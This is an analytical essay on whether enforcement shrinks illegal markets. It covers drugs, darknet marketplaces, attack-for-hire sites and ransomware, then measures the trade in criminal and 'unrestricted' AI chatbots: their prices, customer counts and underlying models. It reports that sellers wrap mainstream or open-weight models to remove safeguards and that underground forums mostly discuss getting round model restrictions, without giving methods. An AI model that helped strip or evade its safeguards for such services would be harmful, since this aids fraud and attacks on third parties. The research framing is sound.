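Simple before-and-after comparisons can also understate an effect. Methamphetamine use was growing before May 1995. Suppose it would have risen by 20 per cent over the next 18 months if the DEA had done nothing. A return to the old level would then still leave use about 17 per cent lower than it would have been without the DEA's action. With fentanyl, the comparison probably overstates the effect, since deaths in much of the country were already falling. In both cases we need to know where the trend was heading, which we cannot learn from a single figure from before the shock.

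### When legal sellers enter

A government can also take customers away from criminals by allowing legal businesses to supply the product. The government doesn't have to remove the illegal sellers, who lose their customers to those businesses if the legal product is cheaper, safer or easier to buy.

The United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920 and ended the national ban in December 1933. Economists estimate from cirrhosis deaths and similar data that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then recovered to 60 or 70 per cent by the later years of the ban. Bootleggers had therefore replaced much of the legal supply. Drinking did not jump when the ban ended, and took about a decade to return to its pre-ban level.

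Legal brewers and distillers took over most of the market. They could run large factories, advertise their brands and sue customers who didn't pay, none of which a bootlegger could do. Illegal distilling continued because it avoided the federal tax on spirits, which was $2 a gallon in 1934. Federal agents still seized thousands of stills a year. Bootleggers also kept their customers in places that remained dry, such as Mississippi, which did not end its ban until 1966.

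The effect of repeal is hard to measure because repeal came during the Great Depression, when many people had little money for drink. Sales might have risen much more in a prosperous year. The national homicide rate fell by about a third between 1933 and 1940, as one would expect if bootleggers had less to fight over, but the economy was also recovering.

Canada's legalisation of cannabis in October 2018 is better documented. At first, illegal sellers charged much less than legal ones. In late 2019, Canadians who reported their purchases to Statistics Canada paid an average of C$10.30 a gram for legal cannabis and C$5.73 for illegal cannabis. There were also few legal shops. By the spring of 2019, Ontario had licensed only 25 for more than 14 million people.

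Legal prices then fell and thousands of shops opened. According to Health Canada's annual survey, the share of cannabis users who usually bought from a legal source rose from 37 per cent in 2019 to 72 per cent in 2024. Some of the other 28 per cent grew their own or got cannabis from friends rather than buying from criminals.

This is a share of users, and the share of cannabis sold could be quite different. Suppose 72 out of 100 users buy one gram a week from legal shops, while the other 28 get three grams a week elsewhere. The legal shops then supply only 72 of the 156 grams, or 46 per cent. Heavy users have the most to gain from a lower price, so they may be slower to switch. The true gap between the two shares may well be smaller than in this example.

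The share of Canadians who told Health Canada they had used cannabis in the past year also rose, from 22 per cent in 2018 to 26 per cent in 2024, though some may simply have become more willing to admit it. Aziani notes that for-profit legalisation has led to more production, stronger products, lower prices and more use among older people. Prices low enough to drive out criminals also attract new customers, and a government that keeps prices up with a high tax gives criminals back some of their advantage.

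Legal sellers can draw customers away from illegal ones only with products the law lets them sell. Canada did not allow cannabis edibles until a year after legalisation, and it still limits a package to 10 milligrams of THC, the main intoxicating ingredient. Illegal sellers offer packages many times stronger, so customers who want those have a reason to keep buying from them. Similarly, an AI company whose mainstream model writes violent fiction can win novelists away from an unrestricted model, but no company can lawfully compete for customers who want help with fraud.

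## Online criminal markets before and after takedowns

Researchers can rarely count what a street dealer sells, but online sellers leave records. They list their products and prices, their customers post reviews, and payments in Bitcoin appear on a public ledger. If customers post 80 reviews in a week for a product that costs $50, the seller probably took in at least $4,000. A researcher who copies a market's pages every day can see which rivals gain sales after the police arrest a seller.

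Many of these records come from darknet markets, which people reach through software such as Tor that hides the location of both the visitor and the site. They work much like eBay. Sellers advertise their goods, mostly drugs, and mail them to buyers, who pay in cryptocurrency. The market or a third party holds the payment in escrow until the buyer confirms delivery, and the buyer then leaves a review. Escrow and reviews provide some of the protection against cheating that courts provide in legal trade. But the administrators can close the site and keep the money they are holding, which is known as an exit scam.

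*Traveling the Silk Road* (2012), by the computer scientist Nicolas Christin, used reviews to estimate sales on Silk Road, the first modern darknet market. The estimate was about $15 million a year, and sales nearly doubled during the nine months of the study.

### Closing a market

The FBI closed Silk Road in October 2013. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) reports that Silk Road's sellers moved elsewhere. Within six weeks the number of dealers had doubled on one rival market, Black Market Reloaded, and more than quadrupled on another, Sheep. Sheep's administrator disappeared the same year with $100 million of its users' money.

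In November 2014, police in the United States and 16 European countries closed several markets at once, including Silk Road 2.0, the successor to the original Silk Road. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that this crackdown, Operation Onymous, affected the trade for less than two months. Many dealers retired, but prices did not rise.

The number of markets took longer to recover than sales did. Ladegaard's *Crime displacement in digital drug markets* reports 19 markets before Operation Onymous, 12 just after it and 22 by mid-May 2015. Sales could recover sooner because the surviving markets had room for more sellers.

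In Operation Bayonet, in 2017, the authorities closed AlphaBay, then the largest market, and many of its users moved to Hansa, a rival that Dutch police were secretly running. The police collected information on the new arrivals before closing Hansa too. Later that year, the University of Sydney's *A distributed resilience among darknet markets* reported that demand seemed unchanged, but that other markets had since closed or suffered attacks and extortion attempts.

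*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) is the broadest study of closures. It uses Bitcoin payments to follow 31 markets between 2011 and 2019, during which 24 closed. The total value of trade across all the markets fell after each closure and recovered in 9 days on average. The median was 3 days, so a few recoveries must have taken much longer.

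Five days after a typical closure, 85 per cent of the regular users whom the researchers would have expected to see were trading on another market. About two-thirds of those who moved chose the same new market, usually the one with the most trade. Buyers and sellers each want to be where the others are, so a large surviving market is an obvious place to meet again.

The users who did not move were mostly small traders. In the transactions the researchers could see, the median user who moved had sent and received about $3,900, compared with about $390 for the median user who didn't. A closure can therefore drive away many users while barely reducing sales.

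Of the 24 closures, only 9 were police raids, while 12 were exit scams and 3 were voluntary shutdowns by administrators. The 9-day average covers all of them, so it doesn't show how long the trade takes to recover from a raid. Darknet trade was also growing for much of this period, so even after returning to its old level, it may have stayed below what it would have reached without the closures, as with methamphetamine after 1995.

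These recoveries are weak evidence about whether newcomers replace lost sellers, because when the police close a market, most of its sellers are still free and still have drugs to sell. They need a new site, and someone will provide one for a share of the sales. Large markets were still appearing years later. Archetyp, which European police closed in June 2025, had more than half a million users and 17,000 listings, according to GI-TOC's *An archetypal drug market*.

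### Arresting a seller quietly

In December 2014 Dutch police arrested a 55-year-old man who sold MDMA under the name HollandOnline. They did not announce the arrest until March 2015, so his rivals had no particular reason to be frightened. He had been taking in about $11,800 a week on a market called Agora.

Ladegaard compared the weekly revenue of established Dutch MDMA sellers on Agora before and after the arrest, leaving out the Christmas period:

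| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HollandOnline | $11,787 | $0 |
| The other 18 sellers | $33,211 | $40,195 |
| Total | $44,998 | $40,195 |

The other sellers' revenue rose by $6,984, which is 59 per cent of HollandOnline's previous revenue. This is close to a direct measurement of the replacement rate, which researchers have struggled to obtain for street dealers. One seller's revenue rose from about $2,100 to $8,900 a week, while several others lost money.

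The true rate could be higher than 59 per cent, because the table leaves out sellers who started after the arrest, or lower, because trade in the rest of Agora was growing and HollandOnline's rivals might have gained some customers anyway. Ladegaard also used a statistical model to adjust for Christmas and technical problems on the site. He describes the estimated fall in Dutch MDMA revenue as significant, but the estimate in his table is only a fifth of its standard error, far too small to distinguish from chance.

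### The arrest of the Xanax King

A public arrest may also frighten sellers the police have not caught. In May 2014, American authorities arrested Jeremy Donagal, known as the Xanax King, whose team of nine sold drugs on Silk Road 2.0. The authorities used his account to send drugs to buyers and arrested about 60 of those buyers. The news came out in early June.

In *Shedding Light on the Dark*, Chan, He and colleagues used reviews to compare sales on Silk Road 2.0 after the arrests with sales by non-American sellers on Agora and Evolution, two markets where the police made no known arrests in the period. Sales had followed similar trends before the news of the arrests. If all three markets would otherwise have continued on the same trend, any extra fall on Silk Road 2.0 was due to the arrests.

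The average seller's transactions fell by 39 per cent and the number of sellers by 56 per cent, according to *Data Dampens Drug Trade on the Dark Web*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. NUS Computing's *Policing the Dark Web* reports that total transactions fell by 70.5 per cent relative to the other two markets. A 2020 working paper had put the three falls at 36, 59 and 77 per cent.

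The Xanax King's account had made only about 60 sales a week, or 0.3 per cent of the site's total, so the loss of his sales cannot explain the result. Chan and colleagues think the arrests scared other sellers. Small and recent sellers, who had less to lose by leaving, reduced their sales most. American arrests also seem to have deterred sellers in other countries. The published version, *Shedding Light on the Dark* (2024), found a stronger effect on sellers of more dangerous drugs.

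But the sales may have moved to other sellers or markets. Reason's *The Economics of Prohibition Doom Plans To Reduce Drug Use*, an article in a libertarian magazine that opposes drug prohibition, notes that larger sellers on Silk Road 2.0 sold more after the arrests and that average prices did not change. Buyers could also go to Agora or Evolution.

If buyers moved from Silk Road 2.0 to the comparison markets, the comparison exaggerates the effect. Suppose Silk Road 2.0 makes 100 sales a week, the comparison markets together make another 100, and 40 weekly sales then move from Silk Road 2.0 to the others. Silk Road 2.0 now makes 60 sales and the others make 140, so its sales have fallen by 57 per cent relative to theirs, although people are buying as many drugs as before.

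Chan and colleagues argued in a working paper that this had not happened. They found no surge of new sellers on Agora or Evolution, and few new sellers there had the same names as sellers on Silk Road 2.0. But sellers who feared the police had good reason to change their names, and buyers could have switched to sellers already on the other markets. Chan and colleagues were more cautious in the published version, where, as Reason notes, they acknowledged that the study could not show whether sellers had moved.

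The FBI estimated that Silk Road 2.0 still had about 150,000 active users and sales of at least $8 million a month in September 2014, three months after the news. The study is good evidence that publicity about an arrest can drive sellers away from a particular site, but much weaker evidence that people bought fewer drugs.

### Attack-for-hire sites

Online criminals who sell only the use of software and servers can reopen after a takedown more easily than drug sellers, who have to obtain and mail a physical product. Attack-for-hire sites, or booters, for example, knock a chosen website or home internet connection offline by flooding it with traffic. Prices start at a few dollars a month, and many customers are teenagers who want to disrupt an online game or a school exam.

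The authorities seized 15 booter domains in December 2018. A 2019 study led by Ben Collier found that attacks fell, but returned to their earlier level in about six weeks. In December 2022 the authorities seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those in operation. They seized 13 more in May 2023.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, used several independent records to measure the effect. Two came from decoy servers that imitate the machines booters exploit. A third came from a security company, Netscout, and a fourth from the numbers that booters publish about themselves. Weekly attacks changed roughly as follows after the first seizures:

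| Record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| AmpPot decoy servers | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Netscout (the type of attack booters most often use) | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Booters' own figures | 55 million | 45 million |

The records differ greatly in how many attacks they count, partly because each covers a different part of the internet and booters have an incentive to exaggerate. But all four show a fall, and attacks recovered within about six weeks. The fall may overstate the effect of the seizures, because attacks often decline around Christmas. The seizures in May 2023 had no clear effect.

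Of the 48 booters in the first group, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second group returned, typically in less than two days. Their operators mostly needed only a new web address, and some had bought spare ones in advance.

The booter sites that reopened after the first seizures had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the old ones. The number of attacks recovered anyway, so other suppliers must have carried out many of them. Vu and colleagues found that small new booters accounted for the recovery in the booters' own figures. After the 2018 seizures, large surviving sites took over much of the business. A market with many small suppliers gives the police more sites to find.

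Some operators did quit. One wrote that his illegal income had become risky and unsustainable. Another offered his booter's source code for sale, which would let a buyer take over the product without writing it. The same could happen with criminal AI services, which people also advertise on hacking forums.

Booters still depend on attack capacity and payment services, which are harder to copy than code. Many small booters rent their capacity from larger ones, and ten suppliers handled 97 per cent of the automated attack requests that Vu and colleagues recorded at the seized sites. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters in 2017, the booters' revenue dropped significantly, although they then switched to cryptocurrency.

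### Ransomware

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to release them. The criminals often also steal the files and threaten to publish them. Many ransomware groups leave most of the attacks to affiliates, who break into companies, use the group's software to lock the files, and share the ransom with the group.

Ransomware groups therefore sell to willing affiliates, but the money comes from victims. If the police shut down a group, its affiliates still want ransomware and can look for another supplier. But they want it only because victims pay. Suppose an affiliate keeps 80 per cent of each $500,000 ransom and half of the victims pay. The affiliate earns an average of $200,000 per attack, and the group earns $50,000. If only a quarter of victims pay, both incomes halve, even though the software works as well as before.

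In February 2024 an international police operation seized servers and websites belonging to LockBit, one of the largest ransomware groups. Vu and colleagues note that the group resurfaced a week later. The operation looks like a failure if judged only by how quickly LockBit came back.

However, the police had also set out to damage LockBit's reputation. They published information about the group on its own website, and reported that it had kept data from victims who had paid to have it deleted. Affiliates had reason to fear that the police knew who they were, and victims had less reason to pay.

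Chainalysis, which supplied ElBahrawy and colleagues' Bitcoin data, estimated that ransomware payments fell 35 per cent, from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. The operation against LockBit may have contributed, but so may better backups and the collapse of another large group, ALPHV, whose leaders apparently stole an affiliate's share of a ransom. Annual totals are not enough to separate these causes, and they tend to rise later as investigators identify more of the criminals' Bitcoin addresses.

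### Frightening buyers and spoiling trust

The police can also warn buyers. A customer who decides not to buy leaves no sale for a rival to pick up.

Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Collier's study found that attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. That comparison makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after count, although something else could have held down attacks on Britain. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but its effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

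The advertisements probably worked best on people who were not very committed. Unlike heroin users, many booter customers wrongly believe that what they are doing is legal, so a warning gives them new information.

The agency later set up fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered. The fake sites attracted about 7,000 visits over two months around the December 2022 seizures, but interest faded within about a week of its peak. The agency revealed the trick in March 2023 so that customers would wonder whether other booters were fakes. On Hack Forums, a popular site for low-level hackers, people were more likely to express fear of arrest than five years earlier. Vu and colleagues cannot say how much of this change the fake sites caused.

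Damaging trust should do most harm where customers cannot easily check what they are buying. Darknet buyers have to trust the seller, the escrow service and the administrator, and criminals often damage that trust themselves. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* tracked sellers' names on 39 markets. It recorded 627 fewer names after Operation Onymous, a police operation, and 910 fewer after Evolution closed in 2015, when its administrators stole their users' money.

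Yet exit scams were the most common cause of closure in ElBahrawy and colleagues' data, and the trade repeatedly recovered from them. People who have been robbed on one market may still think that another is safe. Distrust would reduce the whole trade only if it extended to the other markets. Operation Bayonet was meant to spread distrust in this way, and it made the market people fled to look as dangerous as the one they had left.

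### Sales the records miss

A buyer who meets a seller on a darknet market can place his next order through a private message, leaving no review or sales record on the market. If arrests or closures push people into private channels, researchers may mistake hidden sales for a fall in trade. The booter trade has moved in this direction since Hack Forums closed its booter section in 2016 and sellers dispersed to Telegram and Discord channels. Vu and colleagues could monitor Telegram, but the Discord channels often disappeared before they could collect complete records.

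Name changes create a similar problem. Suppose a market with 100 sellers closes, and 60 of them reappear elsewhere under their old names, 20 reappear under new names and 20 quit. A researcher who matches sellers by name will conclude that 40 quit and will count the 20 renamed sellers as newcomers, which makes replacement look more common than it is.

Bitcoin records don't depend on sellers' names, but they show only payments to addresses that investigators have linked to a market. They exclude cash and other cryptocurrencies, and don't show what a customer bought. None of these online records shows whether a buyer who disappears has stopped using drugs or found a local dealer. Silk Road's sales were well under 1 per cent of the illegal drug trade, so hardly anyone would have noticed even if all its customers had gone back to street dealers.

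## Measurements of the trade in unrestricted and criminal AI services

Researchers know fairly well what criminal AI services charge, but much less about how many people pay for them. They can estimate a darknet market's sales from the customer reviews it publishes, but most criminal AI services publish only prices and sellers' own claims. Researchers have studied these services by counting advertisements, tracing payments, buying subscriptions and reading leaked code.

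### The first count

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this trade. The researchers used 145 search terms related to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to collect 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. GPT-4 sorted the listings first, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Only 25 listings advertised an AI service for crime. They came from 11 sellers, who offered 14 services in total.

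The study's total of 212 services includes 198 chatbots that people had built on two public hosting sites, Poe and FlowGPT. These chatbots already outnumbered the commercial services by 14 to 1 in 2023. The researchers searched the two sites for chatbots with suspicious descriptions and asked each one for malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites. They asked every question three times and counted a chatbot if it gave at least one usable answer.

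The commercial services cost between $5 and $199. Lin and colleagues conclude that AI is the cheaper way to get malicious code, because Charybdis, a conventional piece of malicious software, cost $399. But they compare the services with only that one product, and the $199 was a monthly fee, so two months of the most expensive service cost about as much as Charybdis.

The best-known service, WormGPT, appeared in July 2023 at €109 a month. Lin and colleagues found two cryptocurrency addresses that its seller used only for this business and looked up the payments on the public ledgers. Between 20 July and 12 September, the addresses received 84 payments worth $28,325, or about $16,000 a month. This would be a good income for one person, and it probably came from fewer than 100 customers, though Lin and colleagues call it "staggering".

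Some of those customers may have received nothing. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never got access to any of them, and several forum users complained that they had also paid for WormGPT without getting access. The payments therefore show how much people would pay for a promised criminal chatbot, which could be more than they would pay for a second month of a real one.

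### What sellers charge now

WormGPT's creator closed it later in 2023, blaming the publicity, but other services have since used the name. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes the name as a generic trademark for unrestricted AI, and says these newer services share no code with the original. One of them went on sale around September 2025. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls it WormGPT 4.

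Researchers described two other services in the summer of 2026. One, Kriminal, has an ordinary website that can be found through Google. Its seller denies that it is a disguised version of someone else's model, but ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* found that the site's code listed xAI's Grok as its main engine. The chatbot also named Grok when the researchers asked it. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) accepts this finding because the code and the chatbot's answer agree, but notes that only the code suggests Kriminal also uses Anthropic's Claude.

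The other service is Luciferus, which the security company Sophos found on a hacking forum. According to Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, the seller claims to have built his own large model. Sophos could not verify this and thinks, with low confidence, that the service runs on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Service | Year | Advertised price | Underlying model |
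|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | 2023 | €109 a month | Reportedly GPT-J |
| WormGPT 4 | 2025 | $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life | Undisclosed |
| Kriminal | 2026 | Free, or $12.99 to $99 a month | Grok and others |
| Luciferus | 2026 | $35 to $75 a month on the forum, $22 to $47 on its own website | Possibly Qwen |

The lowest subscription prices seem to have fallen. Monthly subscriptions in Lin and colleagues' study were priced at between $65 and $199. In August 2026 Paubox, an email-security company, reported that a service called MessiahGPT offered 50 free queries and then charged from $8 a month. These are advertised prices from different samples, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

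WormGPT 4's prices also suggest that its seller didn't expect to keep customers for long. Lifetime access cost less than five monthly payments, which makes sense if most customers leave within a few months or the seller plans to quit before they do.

### How many people pay

The best count of customers comes from a leak. Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and ITMO University in St Petersburg examined the source code of a service that used the WormGPT name. Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов*, a newspaper report on their study, says the service had more than 4,000 registered accounts, of which about 200, or just under 5 per cent, had paid subscriptions.

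Those customers were paying for Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model that anyone can download for free. CNews' *Positive Technologies и ИТМО* (2026) adds that the model was instructed to act as an AI without restrictions and based its answers on publicly available articles about cybersecurity. The sellers also advertised automatic network scanning and viruses that rewrite their own code, but neither function existed.

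Neither report gives the service's revenue, but other figures allow a rough estimate. Oleg Skulkin of BI.ZONE, another Russian security company, told Vedomosti that standard subscriptions to services like this cost $20 to $50 a month. At those prices, 200 subscribers would bring in $4,000 to $10,000 a month. This calculation applies Skulkin's price estimate for the whole market to the subscriber count for one service from Positive Technologies and ITMO.

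The sum also assumes that all 200 subscribers pay every month. CNews reported only that about 200 people had bought access, and some may have paid once and left. If 50 pay in a given month, the income is $1,000 to $2,500. But the service may have charged more than Skulkin's standard rate, since Positive Technologies and ITMO found access to disguised general-purpose models selling for $60 to $700.

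*Weaponized AI* (2026), a report from the security company Group-IB, covers more of the market. It found at least three active sellers of self-hosted criminal chatbots, charging between $30 and $200 a month, and said that their customer base "likely exceeds 1,000 users". A thousand subscribers at those prices would pay $30,000 to $200,000 a month. The higher figure is about 0.3 per cent of what ransomware victims paid in 2024, which averaged about $68 million a month. These sellers are not the whole market, but the whole market would have to be many times larger than this for its revenue to be significant compared with that of the crimes it is meant to assist.

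Other counts of users are larger and less reliable. SOCRadar reports that in February 2026 someone on a criminal forum published what they said was the database of wormgpt.ai, one of the copycat sites, with more than 19,000 users. Most registered users of such a site may never pay, judging by the Positive Technologies figures. Kriminal is a small business even by its own figures. It claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about 8 messages each. At its advertised rate of ten cents a message, those messages would have brought in $1,840, plus anything subscribers paid for messages they never sent.

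### Who produces the figures

Most of these numbers come from companies that sell protection against cybercrime, which have a commercial interest in making criminal AI look widespread. ThreatDown, for example, uses a banner on its page to tell readers that they have six months to prepare and to offer them a report to download.

Some of the exaggeration is easy to trace. Group-IB wrote in its report that the customer base "likely" exceeded 1,000, but dropped "likely" from its press release. Vedomosti then repeated the figure without the qualifier.

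The report also says that new discussions of AI on the dark web grew by 371 per cent between 2019 and 2025. Its yearly figures show that nearly all the growth came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. There were 24,084 new discussions that year, 26,134 in 2024 and 23,621 in 2025, so interest has been roughly flat since. These counts include any discussion with an AI keyword in its title, which could be a question, a joke or a complaint about a scam.

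The companies do not always exaggerate. Positive Technologies showed that one service's advertised functions were invented, and Sophos declined to endorse any of Luciferus's claims about performance or privacy. Such findings seem more trustworthy because a company trying to frighten its customers would have little reason to publish them.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, used a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption of the technical side of cybercrime. AI had made the most difference in areas that were already highly automated, such as fake social media accounts, manipulation of search results and some romance scams. Most of the criminals who adopted AI used mainstream products.

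Skulkin describes beginners as the main customers for criminal chatbots, but Hughes and colleagues report that beginners found little use for AI coding tools because they could already get ready-made scripts from other people. Beginners also valued the company and status that come with learning from other hackers, which a chatbot cannot supply.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), an academic study of discussions about fraud on the darknet forum Dread, found that only 0.4 per cent of posts and 0.27 per cent of comments mentioned AI. Names of criminal models such as WormGPT and FraudGPT appeared 109 times, compared with 968 matches for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT.

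However, Check Point Research (2026) points out that the more capable criminals leave far fewer traces in open forums. A fraudster who uses ChatGPT every day has no reason to announce it. The forums are therefore better evidence that criminal AI brands are unpopular than that criminals make little use of AI.

### Other ways to get the same help

A heroin user who cannot find heroin has few good substitutes. Someone who wants a chatbot to write a phishing email has several:

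- He can try to talk a mainstream model into helping. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* analysed more than 7,400 underground posts about AI and found that over 77 per cent were about getting round the restrictions on public models.
- He can buy a stolen account. Rapid7 says that free tools and stolen access to legitimate services are often still the default at the cheap end of the market.
- He can use a free criminal chatbot. Unit 42 describes one called KawaiiGPT, whose creator claimed more than 500 registered users in 2025.
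- He can download an unrestricted open-weight model and run it himself, if he has a suitable computer.

ReliaQuest, another security company, likewise finds that criminals now talk less about purpose-built criminal models than about leading mainstream models and uncensored open-weight ones.

Some people still pay for criminal AI services because a powerful model needs expensive hardware and a subscription spares them the setup. Others don't know about the free models. Nikita Pryamukhin, a malware analyst at the Russian company Solar, told Vedomosti that some customers may believe a "hacker" chatbot is a unique product, and that people who buy tools for cyberattacks are unlikely to ask the police for help getting their money back.

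Some people who look for these tools become victims themselves. OSV (2026), a public database of software security problems, lists a package called wormgpt-cli as containing malicious code, so anyone who installed it put their own computer at risk.

### Lawful sellers and free downloads

Much of the supply of unrestricted AI is legal. No federal policy requires American developers to build particular safeguards into their models. Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, California, openly sells access to open-weight models with most of their usual refusals removed. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes the company's latest model, which is based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai.

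Abliteration says its customers need a model that will do offensive security work. A model that refuses to behave like an attacker is little use to someone testing a network's defences. Gizmodo reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it rejected harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that Abliteration's co-founder wants to help defenders work "as fast as possible", although some security firms prefer to adapt existing models themselves.

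The company keeps a few limits. Its models will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, and they cannot produce images. It does not robustly check who its customers are, so it can serve criminals without knowing it, and critics expect that it will. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the lack of regulation alarming.

This complicates the comparison with legal cannabis, because a lawful company that sells an unrestricted model for security testing may still take customers from the criminal services. That would reduce the criminal services' revenue without reducing the amount of crime.

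Other people give unrestricted models away. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total, but the distribution was very uneven, and each of the ten most popular models had at least 2.5 million. Because a person or an automated program can download the same model many times, nobody can work out from these figures how many people use the models, let alone how many of those people are criminals.

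10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined how people use unrestricted models. It searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended one. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37 per cent. Tools for cybersecurity and for processing documents made up 16 per cent each, and much of the rest was for sexual role-play, fiction or programming. 10a Labs classified 411 applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, and the other 75 per cent as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or malicious purposes.

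A quarter is a substantial share of software projects, but it may not match the share of users, since one popular chatbot for novelists could have more users than a hundred abandoned hacking tools. The figure is consistent with the view that criminals are a minority of those who want unrestricted models, but it doesn't show how large a minority.

Removing these models would be difficult. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original unrestricted models on Hugging Face and 8,164 repackaged copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. It describes the supply as resistant to enforcement because, if the site deletes an original, the copies remain in other people's accounts, and often on other sites too.

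Its own data suggest, however, that many small suppliers depend on a few large ones, as with attack-for-hire sites. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the copies, and one of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face. A single registry, Ollama, which lets people install a model with one command, appears in the instructions of 43 per cent of the applications. Pressure on the large suppliers might make unrestricted models harder for casual users to find, but it would not stop anyone who already had a copy.

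### Why prices are low

An $8 subscription to a criminal chatbot seems too cheap to include much of a risk premium like the one in the price of cocaine. This has several possible reasons, which can't be distinguished from prices alone.

A premium could exist but be too small to notice. Suppose a seller runs a 5 per cent risk of prison each year and would want $200,000 to accept the sentence. He needs $10,000 a year to make up for the risk. With 200 subscribers, he can recover it by charging each an extra $4 a month, but with 20 he needs an extra $42 from each. An online seller can spread his risk over many sales, as a smuggler does with a large load. He also loses nothing when the police seize a copy of a model, because he can make another.

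A criminal AI service can have a low price in dollars and still charge many times its cost of supply, so its price should be compared with that of a similar legal product. By that comparison, the mark-up may be large. Venice.ai, a legal company, charges $0.20 for its uncensored model to read a million tokens, which are pieces of text slightly shorter than a word. Reading a 1,000-token message therefore costs $0.0002. Even if the answer cost 50 times as much as the question, the whole exchange would cost about a cent, while Kriminal charges ten cents. Some of the difference probably reflects the cost of renting Grok, which may be more expensive than Venice's model. As with Miron's estimates for cocaine, the size of the mark-up depends on which legal product we choose for the comparison.

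Enforcement is probably also weak. Lin and colleagues found 25 listings, and 24 of them stayed up between August 2023 and March 2024. Kriminal trades on the open web under its own name. Sellers who seriously feared arrest would presumably be more discreet.

Weak enforcement cannot fully explain why criminal chatbots are cheap, because other criminal AI products cost far more. Group-IB lists complete face-swapping systems at $1,000 to $10,000 and voice-imitation tools at $1,000 to $3,000. Their sellers use similar markets, so they are unlikely to face a much greater threat from the police than chatbot sellers do. A more likely reason for the higher prices is that face-swapping systems are harder to replace with something free, or that they earn their buyers more money.

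Cheap copying limits what a chatbot seller can charge. If he asks for $200 a month, an informed customer will download a free model or pay a lawful company instead. This seems to me the main reason chatbots are cheap, but it doesn't explain why some sellers ask for up to $1,000 a month, as Skulkin reports. If buyers could compare products properly, nobody would pay hundreds of dollars for a model that others supply free.

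Fraud helps to explain both ends of the price range. A seller who delivers nothing, or a free model under a frightening name, has hardly any costs, so he can make a profit at $8 and can also charge $700 to a buyer who doesn't know better. Buyers who have heard about the scams will pay less for all criminal chatbots, even those that work, so sellers of working chatbots struggle to stay in business. Darknet drug markets reduced this problem with reviews and escrow, but a buyer can tell whether a parcel has arrived more easily than whether a chatbot is really a specially trained model.

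Cheap copying and fraud therefore probably matter more than the absence of a risk premium. Nobody has published a study that measures the premium directly, which would require knowing how many sellers there are and how many the police catch, and then checking whether prices rose when the risk of being caught did.

### Which parts of the drug model fit

Sellers can enter the market for criminal chatbots more freely than the market for almost any drug. A new seller needs a website, a way to accept cryptocurrency and a model that he can rent or download. Lin and colleagues' count of listings rose from 2 to 12 in July and August 2023. New sellers also seem to need less knowledge from existing ones than new drug wholesalers do, since the sellers of WormGPT 4 offered buyers its full source code.

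The original seller of WormGPT quit and others soon took up the name, which is replacement in a sense. But he blamed publicity for his decision, so the case doesn't show what would happen after an arrest. We also don't know whether his customers bought from a copycat, went back to ChatGPT or gave up. Nobody has calculated a replacement rate for criminal AI services, as can be done for Dutch MDMA sellers using Ladegaard's data.

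The drug model is least accurate for buyers. No one has published an estimate of the price elasticity of demand for criminal chatbots, but demand for any single service is probably very elastic because there are many substitutes. Demand for paid services as a group could be elastic too, since they compete with free models. If the police made all paid services more expensive, many customers would stop paying and get the same help from free models.

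Unlike enforcement against a drug with inelastic demand, tougher enforcement here could therefore reduce sellers' income while people use AI for crime about as much as before. That would make it harder for a person or an AI system to live off the trade, but it would do little for the victims.

Supply also depends on where the seller gets his model. By March 2024, only four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained were still working. Three had failed because OpenAI retired the old models they ran on, and two because their websites had shut down. The effect of retiring the models resembled that of the DEA shutting down methamphetamine's precursor suppliers, although OpenAI was not trying to close the services, as far as the study shows.

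Kriminal has the same weakness. It rents its models, search engine, hosting and payment system from legitimate companies, any of which could cut it off. ThreatDown thinks relying on several suppliers makes Kriminal resilient, because no single company can see the whole operation and each would have to act on a separate complaint. But if Kriminal lost access to its main model, it would have nothing to sell until it found another. ThreatDown did not test how quickly it could find one.

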